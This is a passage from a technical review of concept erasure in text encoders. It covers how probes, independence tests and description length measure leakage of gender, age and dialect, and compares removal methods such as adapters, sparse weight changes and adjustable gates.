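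With plain accuracy, chance is the share of the largest group, because always guessing that group achieves that score. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) defines chance this way. In the version of BIOS used in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), 53.7% of the biographies describe men, so a plain accuracy of 55% is only 1.3 points above chance. In the same paper's sentiment version of DIAL, 63.1% of the tweets are in standard English, so a probe that scores 63% does no better than always guessing standard English.

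It may still have missed some leakage. Suppose 630 of 1,000 tweets are in standard English and the embedding splits the tweets into two halves, one with 370 standard English tweets and the other with 260. Most tweets in both halves are in standard English, so the best possible plain accuracy is 63.0%, the same as chance. A probe that labels the first half "standard" and the second half "African-American" is right for 58.7% of the standard English tweets and 64.9% of the others, a balanced accuracy of 61.8%. But a probe trained in the ordinary way would label every tweet "standard", for a balanced accuracy of 50%. To find this leakage, researchers have to balance or reweight the probe's training data as well as its score.

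### What a score proves

A probe that beats chance on new texts shows that the embedding contains information about the attribute. The standard measure of that information is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines probing as estimating mutual information.

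For two groups of equal size, gender is worth one bit to someone who knows nothing about a person. If a probe's accuracy is *a*, the mutual information *I* satisfies:

*I* ≥ 1 − H(*a*), where H(*a*) = −*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

At 55% accuracy, H is 0.993, so the embedding contains at least 0.007 bits. The minimum rises to 0.029 bits at 60%, 0.19 at 75% and 0.86 at 98%. These figures assume the accuracy is exact. With 10,000 independent test texts, the margin of error is about one percentage point, and with 500 it is more than four points.

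The true amount can be much larger than this minimum. For example, an embedding might reveal gender with certainty for one text in ten and not at all for the rest. The best probe would be right on that tenth and on half of the others, for an accuracy of 55%. But the embedding would contain 0.1 bits, about 14 times the minimum, and the people who wrote the revealing texts would have no protection. The probe's cross-entropy loss would show this if the probe assigned the correct probability to each text, because the loss would average 0.9 bits instead of the 1 bit of a coin toss. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) likewise finds that accuracy gives a looser bound than cross-entropy.

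Small leaks also add up when an attacker has many texts by one person. If a probe were right on 55% of tweets and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would identify the author's gender 84% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a probe's accuracy on single texts can still understate the risk to authors.

A probe's failure to predict an attribute sets no upper limit on how much information about it the embedding contains. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates. Women's texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. The two groups have the same average, and a linear probe trained in the usual way scores 50%. A small nonlinear network can score 100% by learning to check whether the coordinates have the same sign. The embedding contains the full bit of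 information about gender whichever probe is used. As *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes, the relation between embedding and attribute can be arbitrarily complex without changing the mutual information.

### Choosing a probe

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) summarises the dispute for graph embeddings. Some researchers prefer simple linear probes, so that a good score reflects the embedding rather than the probe's ability to learn. Others prefer nonlinear probes because the embedding may encode the property nonlinearly.

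For attribute removal, the choice of probe is easier because an attacker has no reason to stay with a linear model. A low score from a linear probe is therefore only weak evidence of privacy. A high score is strong evidence of a leak, since even a simple attack works, as when linear probes recovered dialect with about 85% accuracy from adversarially trained DeepMoji classifiers.

Nonlinear probes can find more of the remaining information than linear ones, but they can also fail because of bad starting weights, too little training or overfitting. Recent studies therefore report the best result from several probes or training runs. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy among various nonlinear classifiers. Simai and colleagues train a network with five hidden layers of 128 units for up to 200 epochs, restart it three times and keep the best result. Much of the earlier work used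 probes with a single hidden layer of 100 units.

The maximum tends to overstate leakage slightly, because the best of several useless probes will usually score a little above chance by luck. But Simai and colleagues also favor their removal method by training it five times and reporting the run with the best combination of high task accuracy and low leakage.

No type of probe was strongest on all three datasets. The probes tested on the erased BERT embeddings were a four-layer network, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training embeddings. The table gives plain accuracy in percent.

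| Probe | BIOS, gender | DIAL mention, dialect | DIAL sentiment, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Largest group* | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Four-layer network | 55.6 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Support vector machine | 54.3 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8 | 57.3 | 62.4 |

On the mention data, the neural network scored 2.8 points above chance, while the much simpler nearest-neighbour method scored 7.2 points above. Using only the network would have underestimated the leakage by more than half.

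### Testing for independence

A permutation test checks for any dependence between embedding and attribute without training a classifier. Simai and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of texts. HSIC is high if texts with similar embeddings tend to have the same attribute value. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, it is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are independent.

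With limited data, HSIC is never exactly zero, so the test needs a baseline. Simai and colleagues shuffled the dialect labels 500 times, which breaks any real connection to the embeddings, and recomputed HSIC each time. The test rejects independence if HSIC for the true labels is higher than about 95% of the shuffled values. They ran the test on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets at each of three sample sizes, and the table gives the number of rejections out of 20. If dialect were fully independent of the embedding, about one rejection in 20 would occur by chance.

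| Embeddings | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, both tasks | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Erased, DIAL mention | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Erased, DIAL sentiment | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The erased embeddings look independent of dialect when tested on 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 the test detects a dependence in at least half of the samples. A test that doesn't reject independence may therefore have had too few texts. The removal was still substantial, as HSIC fell at least 84-fold on the mention data and 67-fold on the sentiment data.

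The test is also not entirely neutral here, because the removal method trains its encoder to lower an approximation of HSIC. The encoder can learn to do this without removing all information about the attribute, just as it can learn to fool an adversary. Testing on held-out tweets guards against overfitting to individual texts, but only a different kind of measure can detect information that HSIC misses. Permutation tests also don't show how accurately an attacker could guess the attribute, so they complement probes but don't replace them.

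### Minimum description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by using the probe to compress labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the gender labels. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send all the labels to Bob.

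In the version called online coding, Alice sends Bob the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, at one bit per label for two genders. After each block, both train the same probe, with the same random seed, on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so confident correct predictions take few bits and confident mistakes take many. Alice never has to send the probe's weights, because Bob can reproduce them.

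This example has 16 biographies and two encoders, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the probe gives the correct label the same probability throughout a block.

| Block | A: probability, cost | B: probability, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–4 | no probe, 4.00 bits | no probe, 4.00 bits |
| Labels 5–8 | 0.80, 1.29 bits | 0.50, 4.00 bits |
| Labels 9–16 | 0.95, 0.59 bits | 0.80, 2.58 bits |
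| **Total** | **5.88 bits** | **10.58 bits** |

Suppose that after training on all 16 labels, both probes identify gender in 95% of new biographies. The two encoders would then appear equally leaky by accuracy. Description length distinguishes them because the probe on A can learn to predict gender from a handful of examples, while the probe on B needs more. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, sending the labels would take about 16 bits.

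Voita and Titov demonstrated the difference on embeddings of single words from ELMo, an older language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech. Another predicted a tag they assigned to each word at random, which the probe could learn only by memorising words. On the model's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, and the real ones took 173. Description length also changed less than accuracy when Voita and Titov varied the probe's size.

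They also tested a variational code, which explicitly adds the code length of the probe's weights to that of the labels, and reached the same conclusions. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data, from 0.1% to 100%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the online code rather than a variational one because variational codes often overestimate the description length.

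For attribute removal, a longer description means that an attacker needs more labelled examples. This hinders an attacker who knows the gender of only a few hundred people, but not one with 100,000 labelled texts. Mutual information does not account for the number of examples needed. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes it as the theoretical limit on what anyone could extract, and proposes a measure that takes limited data into account.

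Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues brought description length to attribute removal, and on PAN16 it sometimes gives a different result from the probe's F1 score. For age, BERT's own embedding had an F1 score of 59.0 and a description length of 295.4 without an adversary. After training with Adversarial Scrubber, F1 rose to 62.4, which indicates more leakage, but description length also rose, to 302.8, which indicates less.

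A description length is a meaningful measure of leakage only if it is shorter than the message needed to send the labels without a probe, and these description lengths may not be. The training set has 160,000 tweets with two possible labels each, so sending the labels without a probe would take 160 kilobits. If the reported numbers are in kilobits, as Voita and Titov's are, using the probe nearly doubled that length. The likely reason is overfitting, since the probes were neural networks with a software library's default settings and may often have been confident and wrong. Differences of a few kilobits between these description lengths may reflect the probes' overconfidence as much as the embeddings.

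### Do the probes work on other people?

Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their probes for gender and age on tweets from the same small dataset. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked whether those probes had learned anything general about gender and age. They distinguished cues that work in most contexts, such as the phrase "as a mother", from cues that work only in one kind of text and from coincidences in a finite sample.

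They repeated the PAN16 experiments with the original code, but set aside 10,000 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to other collections. One was a set of 49,600 new tweets by 100 authors, whom they labelled in the same way as PAN16. Another was a public set of tweets with manual gender labels. The rest were blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. All test sets had equal numbers from each group, so chance accuracy was 50%.

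| Test data | Age, without → with adversary | Gender, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets by other authors | 67.9 → 53.5 | 56.8 → 53.7 |
| New tweets by 100 authors | – | 50.9 → 52.6 |
| Public gender-labelled tweets | – | 51.6 → 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 → 55.1 | 50.9 → 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 → 50.3 | 50.4 → 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 → 50.2 | 50.3 → 48.3 |

Outside PAN16, most probes scored within about one point of chance, even on the encoder trained without an adversary. The main exception was age in blogs, where the probe on the adversarially trained encoder reached 55.1%, higher than on PAN16. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage was restricted to one data sample and would not bias decisions about new texts.

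To see what the probes had picked up, they also trained ten probes on random halves of the training data and collected the tweets that all ten classified correctly with high confidence. Without an adversary, a few short phrases dominated the predictions, but these had no obvious connection to gender or age. When 28 people rated some of the most confidently classified tweets on a nine-point scale from "man" to "woman", the averages were 4.68 for tweets by men and 5.69 for tweets by women, a difference that was not significant. This suggests that the cues were not obvious to people, though a network can use patterns that readers don't notice.

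The results seriously weaken the inference from the original study that a probe score of 60% on PAN16 shows an encoder has learned a general representation of gender. The encoder may instead have learned features that happen to separate the men and women in this dataset.

But the results do not show that the encoder hides gender in new texts. Barrett and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on PAN16 tweets still worked on hotel reviews, but did not train new probes on the reviews' embeddings. By Elazar and Goldberg's definition, gender still leaks if an attacker with labelled reviews can train a new probe that recovers it. A transferred probe can fail because the reviews' embeddings contain no gender information or because the reviews express gender differently from the tweets. Transfer is difficult even for systems designed for it, as the near-chance results of the PAN16 competition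 showed.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar and Goldberg's main warning still holds. The adversary's score was a poor guide to leakage, because new probes recovered age and gender from PAN16 tweets even when the authors were new. The follow-up did not test dialect, for which the leakage was larger. Leakage that is specific to a sample also still matters for privacy if an organisation shares the embeddings of the people in that sample.

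### The same authors in training and test data

When a dataset is split by tweet rather than by author, a probe can score well by recognising individual authors, because all tweets by one author have the same gender label. If the probe learns that tweets about a certain football club come from one particular man, it will label his test tweets correctly even if it has learned nothing about how men's tweets differ from women's. Suppose an embedding identifies the author of 20% of the tweets and contains no other information about gender. A probe would be right on those 20% and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 60%. Elazar and Goldberg found almost exactly this accuracy for gender, 60.1%. On tweets by authors who were not in the training data, the same probe would score 50%.

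We can't tell from Barrett and colleagues' results how much of the original leakage came from this effect. Without an adversary, gender accuracy was 3.3 points lower with separate authors than in the original study, which is consistent with the explanation, but age accuracy was 8.5 points higher. Their training set was also smaller, which they suggest may explain part of the difference for gender.

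Either result is uncertain because the test tweets come from so few people. PAN16 has about 400 usable tweets per author, so 10,000 test tweets represent roughly 25 people. A few unusual authors could raise or lower the score by several points. Significance tests that treat the tweets as 10,000 independent cases greatly overstate the evidence.

The risk of author overlap between training and test data varies by dataset. DIAL draws on 2.8 million users, so few of the 166,000 training tweets are likely to share an author, and BIOS should contain few people with several biographies. The risk is much higher in PAN16, which later studies of removal modules continue to use without saying whether they separate authors between training and test data. If they don't, the near-chance scores after removal are more convincing, since the probes failed even on authors they had seen in training. But the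 high scores before removal may partly reflect traces of individual authors, which the module may have removed along with the protected attribute.

Balanced accuracy makes the problem worse for small groups. The six PAN16 authors who are 65 or older count for a fifth of the score. If each has the same number of test tweets, a probe that learns to recognise one of them gains 3.3 points, provided it loses nothing on the other groups. That is more than twice the 1.3-point margin that Masoudian and colleagues found for age after removal.

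## Removal modules that can be switched on and off: adapters and sparse subnetworks

Adversarial fine-tuning overwrites the encoder's weights, which reduces the gender information in every text's embedding, including texts for which gender matters. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) give the example of a search engine that should ignore gender when someone asks how to become a CEO but may need it when someone asks about early symptoms of pregnancy. The operator could keep several versions of the encoder, but two attributes require four versions (removing neither, gender, age or both) and five attributes require 32, each with 110 million weights if the encoder is BERT-Base.

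Removal modules store the changes that remove an attribute separately from the main model, so the operator can switch them on for some texts and off for others. This is better suited to making a system ignore the attribute than to keeping the attribute private, because anyone who receives embeddings made with the module off also receives the attribute information. The two main studies measured task accuracy and leakage with the modules on and off, but did not test a way of deciding which texts need gender information.

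### Adapters

An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into the layers of a larger one, whose weights stay fixed. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) designed the standard version for text in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. Their adapter compresses a vector of *d* numbers to *m* numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to the original vector. The adapter's weights start near zero, so at first it barely changes the vector.

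One adapter has 2*md* + *d* + *m* weights, which is 99,136 for BERT-Base (*d* = 768) with *m* = 64. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, BERT-Large scored 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. The adapters added 3.6% as many weights per task as full fine-tuning trains.

Taking out an adapter restores the original encoder exactly. But if one adapter has learned both to predict occupations and to remove gender information, taking it out also removes what it learned about occupations. An earlier method, included in the Python package *FairLangProc* (2025), trains a removal adapter first and then stacks a task adapter on top. Kumar and colleagues point out that the task adapter then depends on the removal adapter, so the operator cannot use them independently.

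### DAM and its fusion layer

Kumar and colleagues call their system DAM, for Debiasing with Adapter Modules. It has one adapter for the task and one for each protected attribute, and BERT's own weights stay fixed throughout training:

1. Train the task adapter on the task alone.
2. Train each removal adapter against an adversary, using gradient reversal and no task loss.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer, which combines their outputs, on the sum of the task loss and all the removal losses.

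To switch removal off, the operator uses the task adapter's output and skips the fusion layer.

*AdapterFusion* (Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) introduced the fusion layer to let a model draw on adapters from several tasks. The layer compares the text's current vector with each adapter's output to assign the adapters weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies the outputs by a trained matrix and takes their weighted average.

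The table gives results for BERT-Base in percent, with task accuracy first, then the probe's balanced accuracy for each attribute. For PAN16, removal targeted gender and age together.

| Method | BIOS: task / gender | FDCL18: task / dialect | PAN16: task / gender / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance for the probe* | 50 | 50 | 50 / 20 |
| Task adapter only | 84.8 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 95.9 | 92.3 / 70.0 / 42.9 |
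| One adapter for task and removal | 84.4 / 60.9 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.9 / 52.9 / 21.8 |
| DAM | 84.9 / 58.9 | 84.8 / 73.5 | 92.4 / 51.6 / 22.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with removal | 84.2 / 58.4 | 84.2 / 73.0 | 92.4 / 52.0 / 27.4 |

DAM removed about half of the probe's margin over chance on BIOS and FDCL18 and more than 90% on PAN16, without lowering task accuracy. Full fine-tuning against an adversary did about as well, except on age, where DAM did better. Kumar and colleagues write that full fine-tuning could not remove age when it also had to remove gender. But in their results it lowered the probe's score for age from 42.3% to 27.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three runs, so a single bad run may explain much of the gap between it and DAM.

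It is less clear that the removal adapters make DAM work. Kumar and colleagues found that the fusion layer gave the task adapter a weight close to 1 and the removal adapters weights only slightly above 0. Without a task loss, the removal adapters may also have learned to give every text the same output, and adding a small amount of a constant vector would not hide gender. Most of the removal may therefore come from the fusion layer's own matrices, which are trained on the removal losses. A fusion layer on top of the task adapter alone would have tested this, but the study does not include one.

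The fusion layer also makes DAM large. DAM trains 24.8 million weights, equal to 23% of BERT-Base's total. Most of these are probably in the fusion layer, since *I2I* (2023) reports that one fusion layer is 20–40% of the size of the pretrained model. Each fusion layer is trained to remove a particular set of attributes, so an operator who sometimes wants to remove gender, sometimes age and sometimes both needs three fusion layers.

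### ModDiffy: sparse changes to the weights

ModDiffy, a system by Hauzenberger and colleagues, stores a removal module as a list of changes to the encoder's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and δ for the changes that remove gender, the encoder uses θ + δ with the module on and θ with it off. Most entries of δ are zero, so the module takes little space. The encoder has the same size and structure either way.

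The idea builds on *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, in which Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) used sparse weight changes to teach an encoder new tasks. They matched the average GLUE score of full fine-tuning by changing 0.5% of BERT-Large's weights per task.

ModDiffy trains each removal module on the sum of three losses:

- The task loss keeps the task predictions accurate while the module is on. The same task classifier reads the embeddings with and without the module, which keeps both kinds of embedding in the same space.
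- The removal loss comes from an adversary with gradient reversal or from maximum mean discrepancy, explained below.
- The sparsity loss penalises the number of non-zero changes, known as the L0 norm.

Training cannot lower the L0 norm directly. Shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count as it was, so the gradient is zero. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this by multiplying each weight by a random mask between 0 and 1 and training the probability that the mask is zero. In ModDiffy, each possible change has a trainable number *b*, and its mask is:

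*m* = min(1, max(0, 3*s* − 1.5)), where *s* = σ(log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + *b*)

Here *u* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If *b* = 0, then *s* = *u*, so a draw of 0.3 gives a mask of 0, a draw of 0.7 gives 0.6 and a draw of 0.9 gives 1. The change is active half of the time. In general, the mask is non-zero with probability σ(*b*). This probability varies smoothly with *b*, so its sum over all masks can replace the count in the loss. Training starts with *b* = 5, where nearly every change is active, and lowers *b* for changes that help too little to justify their penalty. At *b* = −3, a change is active 4.7% of the time.

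After the initial training, Hauzenberger and colleagues keep only the largest weight changes, covering at most 1% of BERT-Base's weights, and train these a little longer. The module is small only from this point, because during the initial training every weight in the encoder has a possible change and a mask.

Two schedules for training the removal modules have been compared. In parallel training, each batch of texts is used first to update the encoder and task classifier on the task, then to update the removal modules while the encoder's weights stay fixed. Post-hoc training updates only the removal modules, after the encoder and task classifier have been trained. It suits an encoder that is already in use, while parallel training lets the task classifier adapt to embeddings with the attribute removed.

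### Maximum mean discrepancy

An adversary searches for any feature that separates women from men. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the averages of a fixed set of features. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used it to remove personal traits such as age and gender from tabular data. If φ turns an embedding into a list of features, the loss is:

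MMD = ‖ average of φ(*h(x)*) over women − average of φ(*h(x)*) over men ‖²

If φ left the embedding unchanged, minimizing the loss would match only the groups' average embeddings, and a nonlinear probe could still predict gender. The usual choice is therefore a Gaussian kernel, *k* = e^(−γ·distance²), which scores the similarity of two embeddings and amounts to comparing infinitely many features. The loss becomes the average similarity among women, plus the average among men, minus twice the average between women and men. With unlimited data, it is zero only if both groups have the same distribution.

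The four-point embedding from the section on probes shows the difference. Women's texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both groups average to (0, 0). With γ = 0.25, the average similarity is 0.568 within each group and 0.368 between them. MMD is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, so the encoder still gets a signal to bring the groups together.

MMD avoids the instability of training an encoder against an adversary, but it removed less protected information than adversarial training did. The table has the same format as the one for DAM. The "single set of changes" was trained for the task and removal together, so the operator cannot switch off removal alone.

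| Method | BIOS: task / gender | FDCL18: task / dialect | PAN16: task / gender / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no removal | 84.1 / 67.2 | 82.0 / 93.0 | 93.5 / 70.4 / 53.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, adversary | 84.2 / 56.9 | 81.9 / 84.5 | 93.0 / 51.7 / 33.9 |
| Single set of changes, adversary | 84.5 / 62.4 | 81.6 / 66.8 | 92.9 / 54.7 / 29.7 |
| ModDiffy parallel, adversary | 84.2 / 53.7 | 81.2 / 75.4 | 93.8 / 52.3 / 28.3 |
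| ModDiffy post-hoc, adversary | 84.5 / 61.6 | 81.3 / 66.0 | 93.6 / 52.6 / 30.9 |
| ModDiffy parallel, MMD | 84.5 / 58.8 | 81.3 / 85.5 | 93.6 / 52.7 / 29.4 |
| ModDiffy post-hoc, MMD | 84.3 / 64.5 | 81.2 / 91.1 | 93.6 / 66.9 / 47.4 |

ModDiffy's task accuracy stayed within one point of the untreated encoder's on all three datasets. MMD left more leakage than the adversary in every comparison, though only slightly more with parallel training on PAN16. The gap was largest for dialect. Hauzenberger and colleagues link this to FDCL18 having more than two attribute labels, but their version of the dataset has only two dialects. Another possible reason is noise, since each update estimates the averages of 768-dimensional embeddings from a batch of only 64 texts.

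ModDiffy did not beat the comparable baselines on FDCL18, although the paper says it did so in all configurations. With an adversary, the parallel version left the dialect probe at 75.4%, compared with 66.8% for the single set of changes, though both results varied widely between runs.

The 53.7% figure for gender on BIOS probably understates the leakage. Both this study and the DAM study repeated some training biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. If the probes trained on the same balanced data, they could not learn to infer gender from occupation, but an attacker with ordinary biographies could.

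In *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) also propose a removal loss that needs no adversary. It pushes each group's embeddings towards the same normal distribution instead of comparing the groups with each other, which they say makes training simpler and more stable.

### How small the modules are

With an adversary and parallel training, the gender module for PAN16 changed 0.01% of BERT-Base's weights, or about 11,000. The gender module for BIOS changed 0.27%, the dialect module for FDCL18 0.18%, and the age module for PAN16 the full 1% allowed. The age module changed 7% of the weights in the top layer but only 0.21% in the bottom one, while the BIOS gender module's changes were spread more evenly across layers.

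Hauzenberger and colleagues take a module's size as a sign of how much the encoder must change to hide an attribute. That may be right, but the modules don't show where the encoder stores gender. In their experiments, modules trained with different random seeds changed largely different weights, so many different sets of changes seem to work about equally well.

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) search an ordinary trained model for a subnetwork that doesn't rely on the unwanted attribute. They then delete the other weights and leave the remaining ones unchanged.

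### Adding the gender and age modules together

Because ModDiffy's modules are lists of changes to the same weights, an operator can switch on two at once by using θ + δ(gender) + δ(age). The two modules were not trained together, so this may not work. Suppose the encoder multiplies a cue that reveals both gender and age by a weight of 1. Each module alone learns a change of −1, which sets the weight to 0 and removes the cue. With both modules on, the weight is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the cue returns with its sign reversed, and a new probe can detect it as accurately as before.

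Hauzenberger and colleagues tested such sums on PAN16. The table gives probe accuracy for gender, then age, with an adversarial removal loss. Without removal, accuracy was 70.4 for gender and 53.6 for age with BERT-Base, and 64.8 and 46.8 with the much smaller BERT-Mini.

| Encoder and training | Gender module | Age module | Both added | One module trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, parallel | 53.0 / 32.2 | 53.8 / 30.1 | 52.8 / 30.2 | 52.3 / 28.3 |
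| BERT-Base, post-hoc | 57.0 / 45.4 | 63.7 / 31.7 | 57.7 / 32.0 | 52.6 / 30.9 |
| BERT-Mini, parallel | 55.9 / 41.7 | 61.3 / 37.6 | 60.7 / 39.6 | 55.5 / 33.7 |
| BERT-Mini, post-hoc | 55.7 / 42.7 | 62.3 / 34.8 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 56.7 / 35.1 |

The good result for BERT-Base with parallel training is weak evidence about how well modules combine, because either module alone already removed most of both attributes. Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest this is because gender and age are correlated in this dataset. Another possibility is that both modules removed traces of individual authors, which reveal both gender and age.

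The post-hoc modules for BERT-Base are a better test because each worked mainly on its own attribute. When both were added, they kept almost all of their separate effects, but accuracy on the mention task fell from 93.7% with either module alone to 92.3% with both.

The gender and age modules interfered with each other on BERT-Mini. Adding the age module to the parallel gender module raised the gender probe's score from 55.9% to 60.7%, almost as high as with the age module alone. Age leakage was also higher than with the age module alone. A single module trained on both attributes did better than adding the two separate modules together, for both encoders and both schedules, but training one for every combination brings back some of the overhead that separate modules were meant to avoid.

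DAM combines the two removals differently, by training its fusion layer on both removal losses once the adapters are finished. On BERT-Base, probes scored 51.6% for gender and 22.0% for age when DAM was trained to remove both attributes, about as low as when it was trained to remove only gender (52.7%) or only age (21.2%).

An easier remedy might be to add the modules at less than full strength. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model for each demographic group in a hate-speech dataset, then added up the weight changes and multiplied the sum by a single number. Training accuracy was highest when that number was 0.8 for the gender groups and 0.5 for the racial groups, rather than 1 (full strength). They measured accuracy and the fairness of predictions, not leakage, and they warn that a change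 that helps one group can harm another when the changes are added together.

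## Gates that scale down embedding dimensions

DAM and ModDiffy switch each removal module fully on or off. To remove only part of the gender information, for example to keep search results accurate, an operator has to train another module with a weaker removal loss. Masoudian and colleagues designed ConGater (Controllable Gate Adapter) with an adjustable strength. They train the module once at full strength, and the operator can then choose any strength from none to full each time the encoder runs.

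ConGater uses a gate, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by the matching number. A value of 0.9 barely changes the coordinate, while 0.1 nearly erases it.

### From block output to gated output

BERT-Base consists of 12 transformer blocks, each of which passes vectors of 768 numbers to the next. ConGater adds a small network after every block. If *h* is a vector that leaves the block, the network does the following:

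1. It compresses *h* to a shorter vector and applies tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.
2. It expands the result back to 768 numbers, called *v*.
3. It turns each number in *v* into a gate value with an adjustable sigmoid.
4. It multiplies each coordinate of *h* by its gate value and passes the product to the next block.

The sentence embedding comes from the gated output of the last block. The adjustable sigmoid is:

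gate(*x*) = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + e^*x*)

Here *x* is one number in *v*, and ω is the strength setting, between 0 and 1. The table shows the gate values for a coordinate that the network marks for suppression (*x* = −2) and one that it marks for keeping (*x* = 2).

| ω | Gate at *x* = −2 | Gate at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

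The formula is the ordinary sigmoid σ(*x*) when ω = 1. When ω = 0, every gate is 1, so the block's output is unchanged.

At settings in between, the output is a weighted average of the original vector and the fully gated one. If *s* = log₂(ω + 1), the formula becomes (1 − *s*) + *s* · σ(*x*), and the two vectors have equal weight at ω ≈ 0.41. No gate value can fall below 1 − *s*, so at ω = 0.4 every coordinate keeps at least 51% of its size. The effect on the final embedding is less regular because each gate changes the input of the next block.

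A gate has as many weights as an adapter with the same bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 384 numbers, the 12 gates have 7.1 million weights, 6.5% as many as BERT-Base. But a gate can only shrink the coordinates of *h* without changing their signs, while an adapter adds a vector to *h* and can move it in many directions.

A gate also has to act on many coordinates to hide gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trained classifiers on a BERT model's embeddings and found five coordinates that each predicted gender fairly well on their own. Suppressing one of them would leave the other four. Shrinking all of them can hurt the task. For instance, if gender moves two coordinates in the same direction and occupation moves them in opposite directions, shrinking either coordinate weakens both signals.

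### Training only at zero and full strength

The training algorithm keeps two sets of weights apart. The task parameters are those of the encoder and the task classifier, and the gate parameters are those of the small networks. ConGater can use either of ModDiffy's two schedules. In parallel training, each cycle has two steps:

1. Set ω to 0 and update the task parameters on the task loss.
2. Set ω to 1, freeze the task parameters and update the gate parameters on the sum of the task loss and the adversarial loss.

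Post-hoc training completes all of step 1 before starting step 2. The adversarial loss comes from five two-layer networks behind a gradient reversal layer. For the classification tasks, Masoudian and colleagues used parallel training for 15 epochs with λ = 1.

In the algorithm printed in the ConGater paper, the task parameters change only while ω is 0, when the gates have no effect. The removal loss therefore can't affect the task classifier, although the paper states that parallel training exposes the classifier to it indirectly. Switching ConGater off should therefore give back an ordinary fine-tuned encoder. Removing gender should also be harder with gates than with adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder, because the gates must hide gender while keeping the embeddings usable by a classifier trained only on ungated ones.

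Training never uses partial gate settings. This saves compute, since one run covers every strength, but neither loss ensures that ω = 0.4 removes a useful amount of information. Checking whether it does requires probes trained at that setting.

### Results at full strength

Masoudian and colleagues compared ConGater with full fine-tuning and with standard adapters, each with and without an adversary. On PAN16, they trained separate gates for gender and age. The table gives task accuracy, then the probe's balanced accuracy, both in percent. Chance for the probe is 20% for age and 50% for the other attributes.

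| Encoder and method | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT-Base** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 84.6 / 67.3 | 81.0 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 69.6 | 93.6 / 42.3 |
| Adapter | 84.3 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 93.3 | 92.4 / 70.7 | 92.4 / 42.4 |
| Fine-tuning, adversary | 84.0 / 60.8 | 81.0 / 84.4 | 92.4 / 59.8 | 92.4 / 31.3 |
| Adapter, adversary | 84.2 / 61.9 | 79.8 / 75.6 | 92.2 / 54.2 | 92.1 / 21.7 |
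| ConGater | 85.0 / 58.7 | 81.0 / 67.5 | 93.8 / 55.3 | 93.8 / 21.3 |
| **RoBERTa-Base** | | | | |
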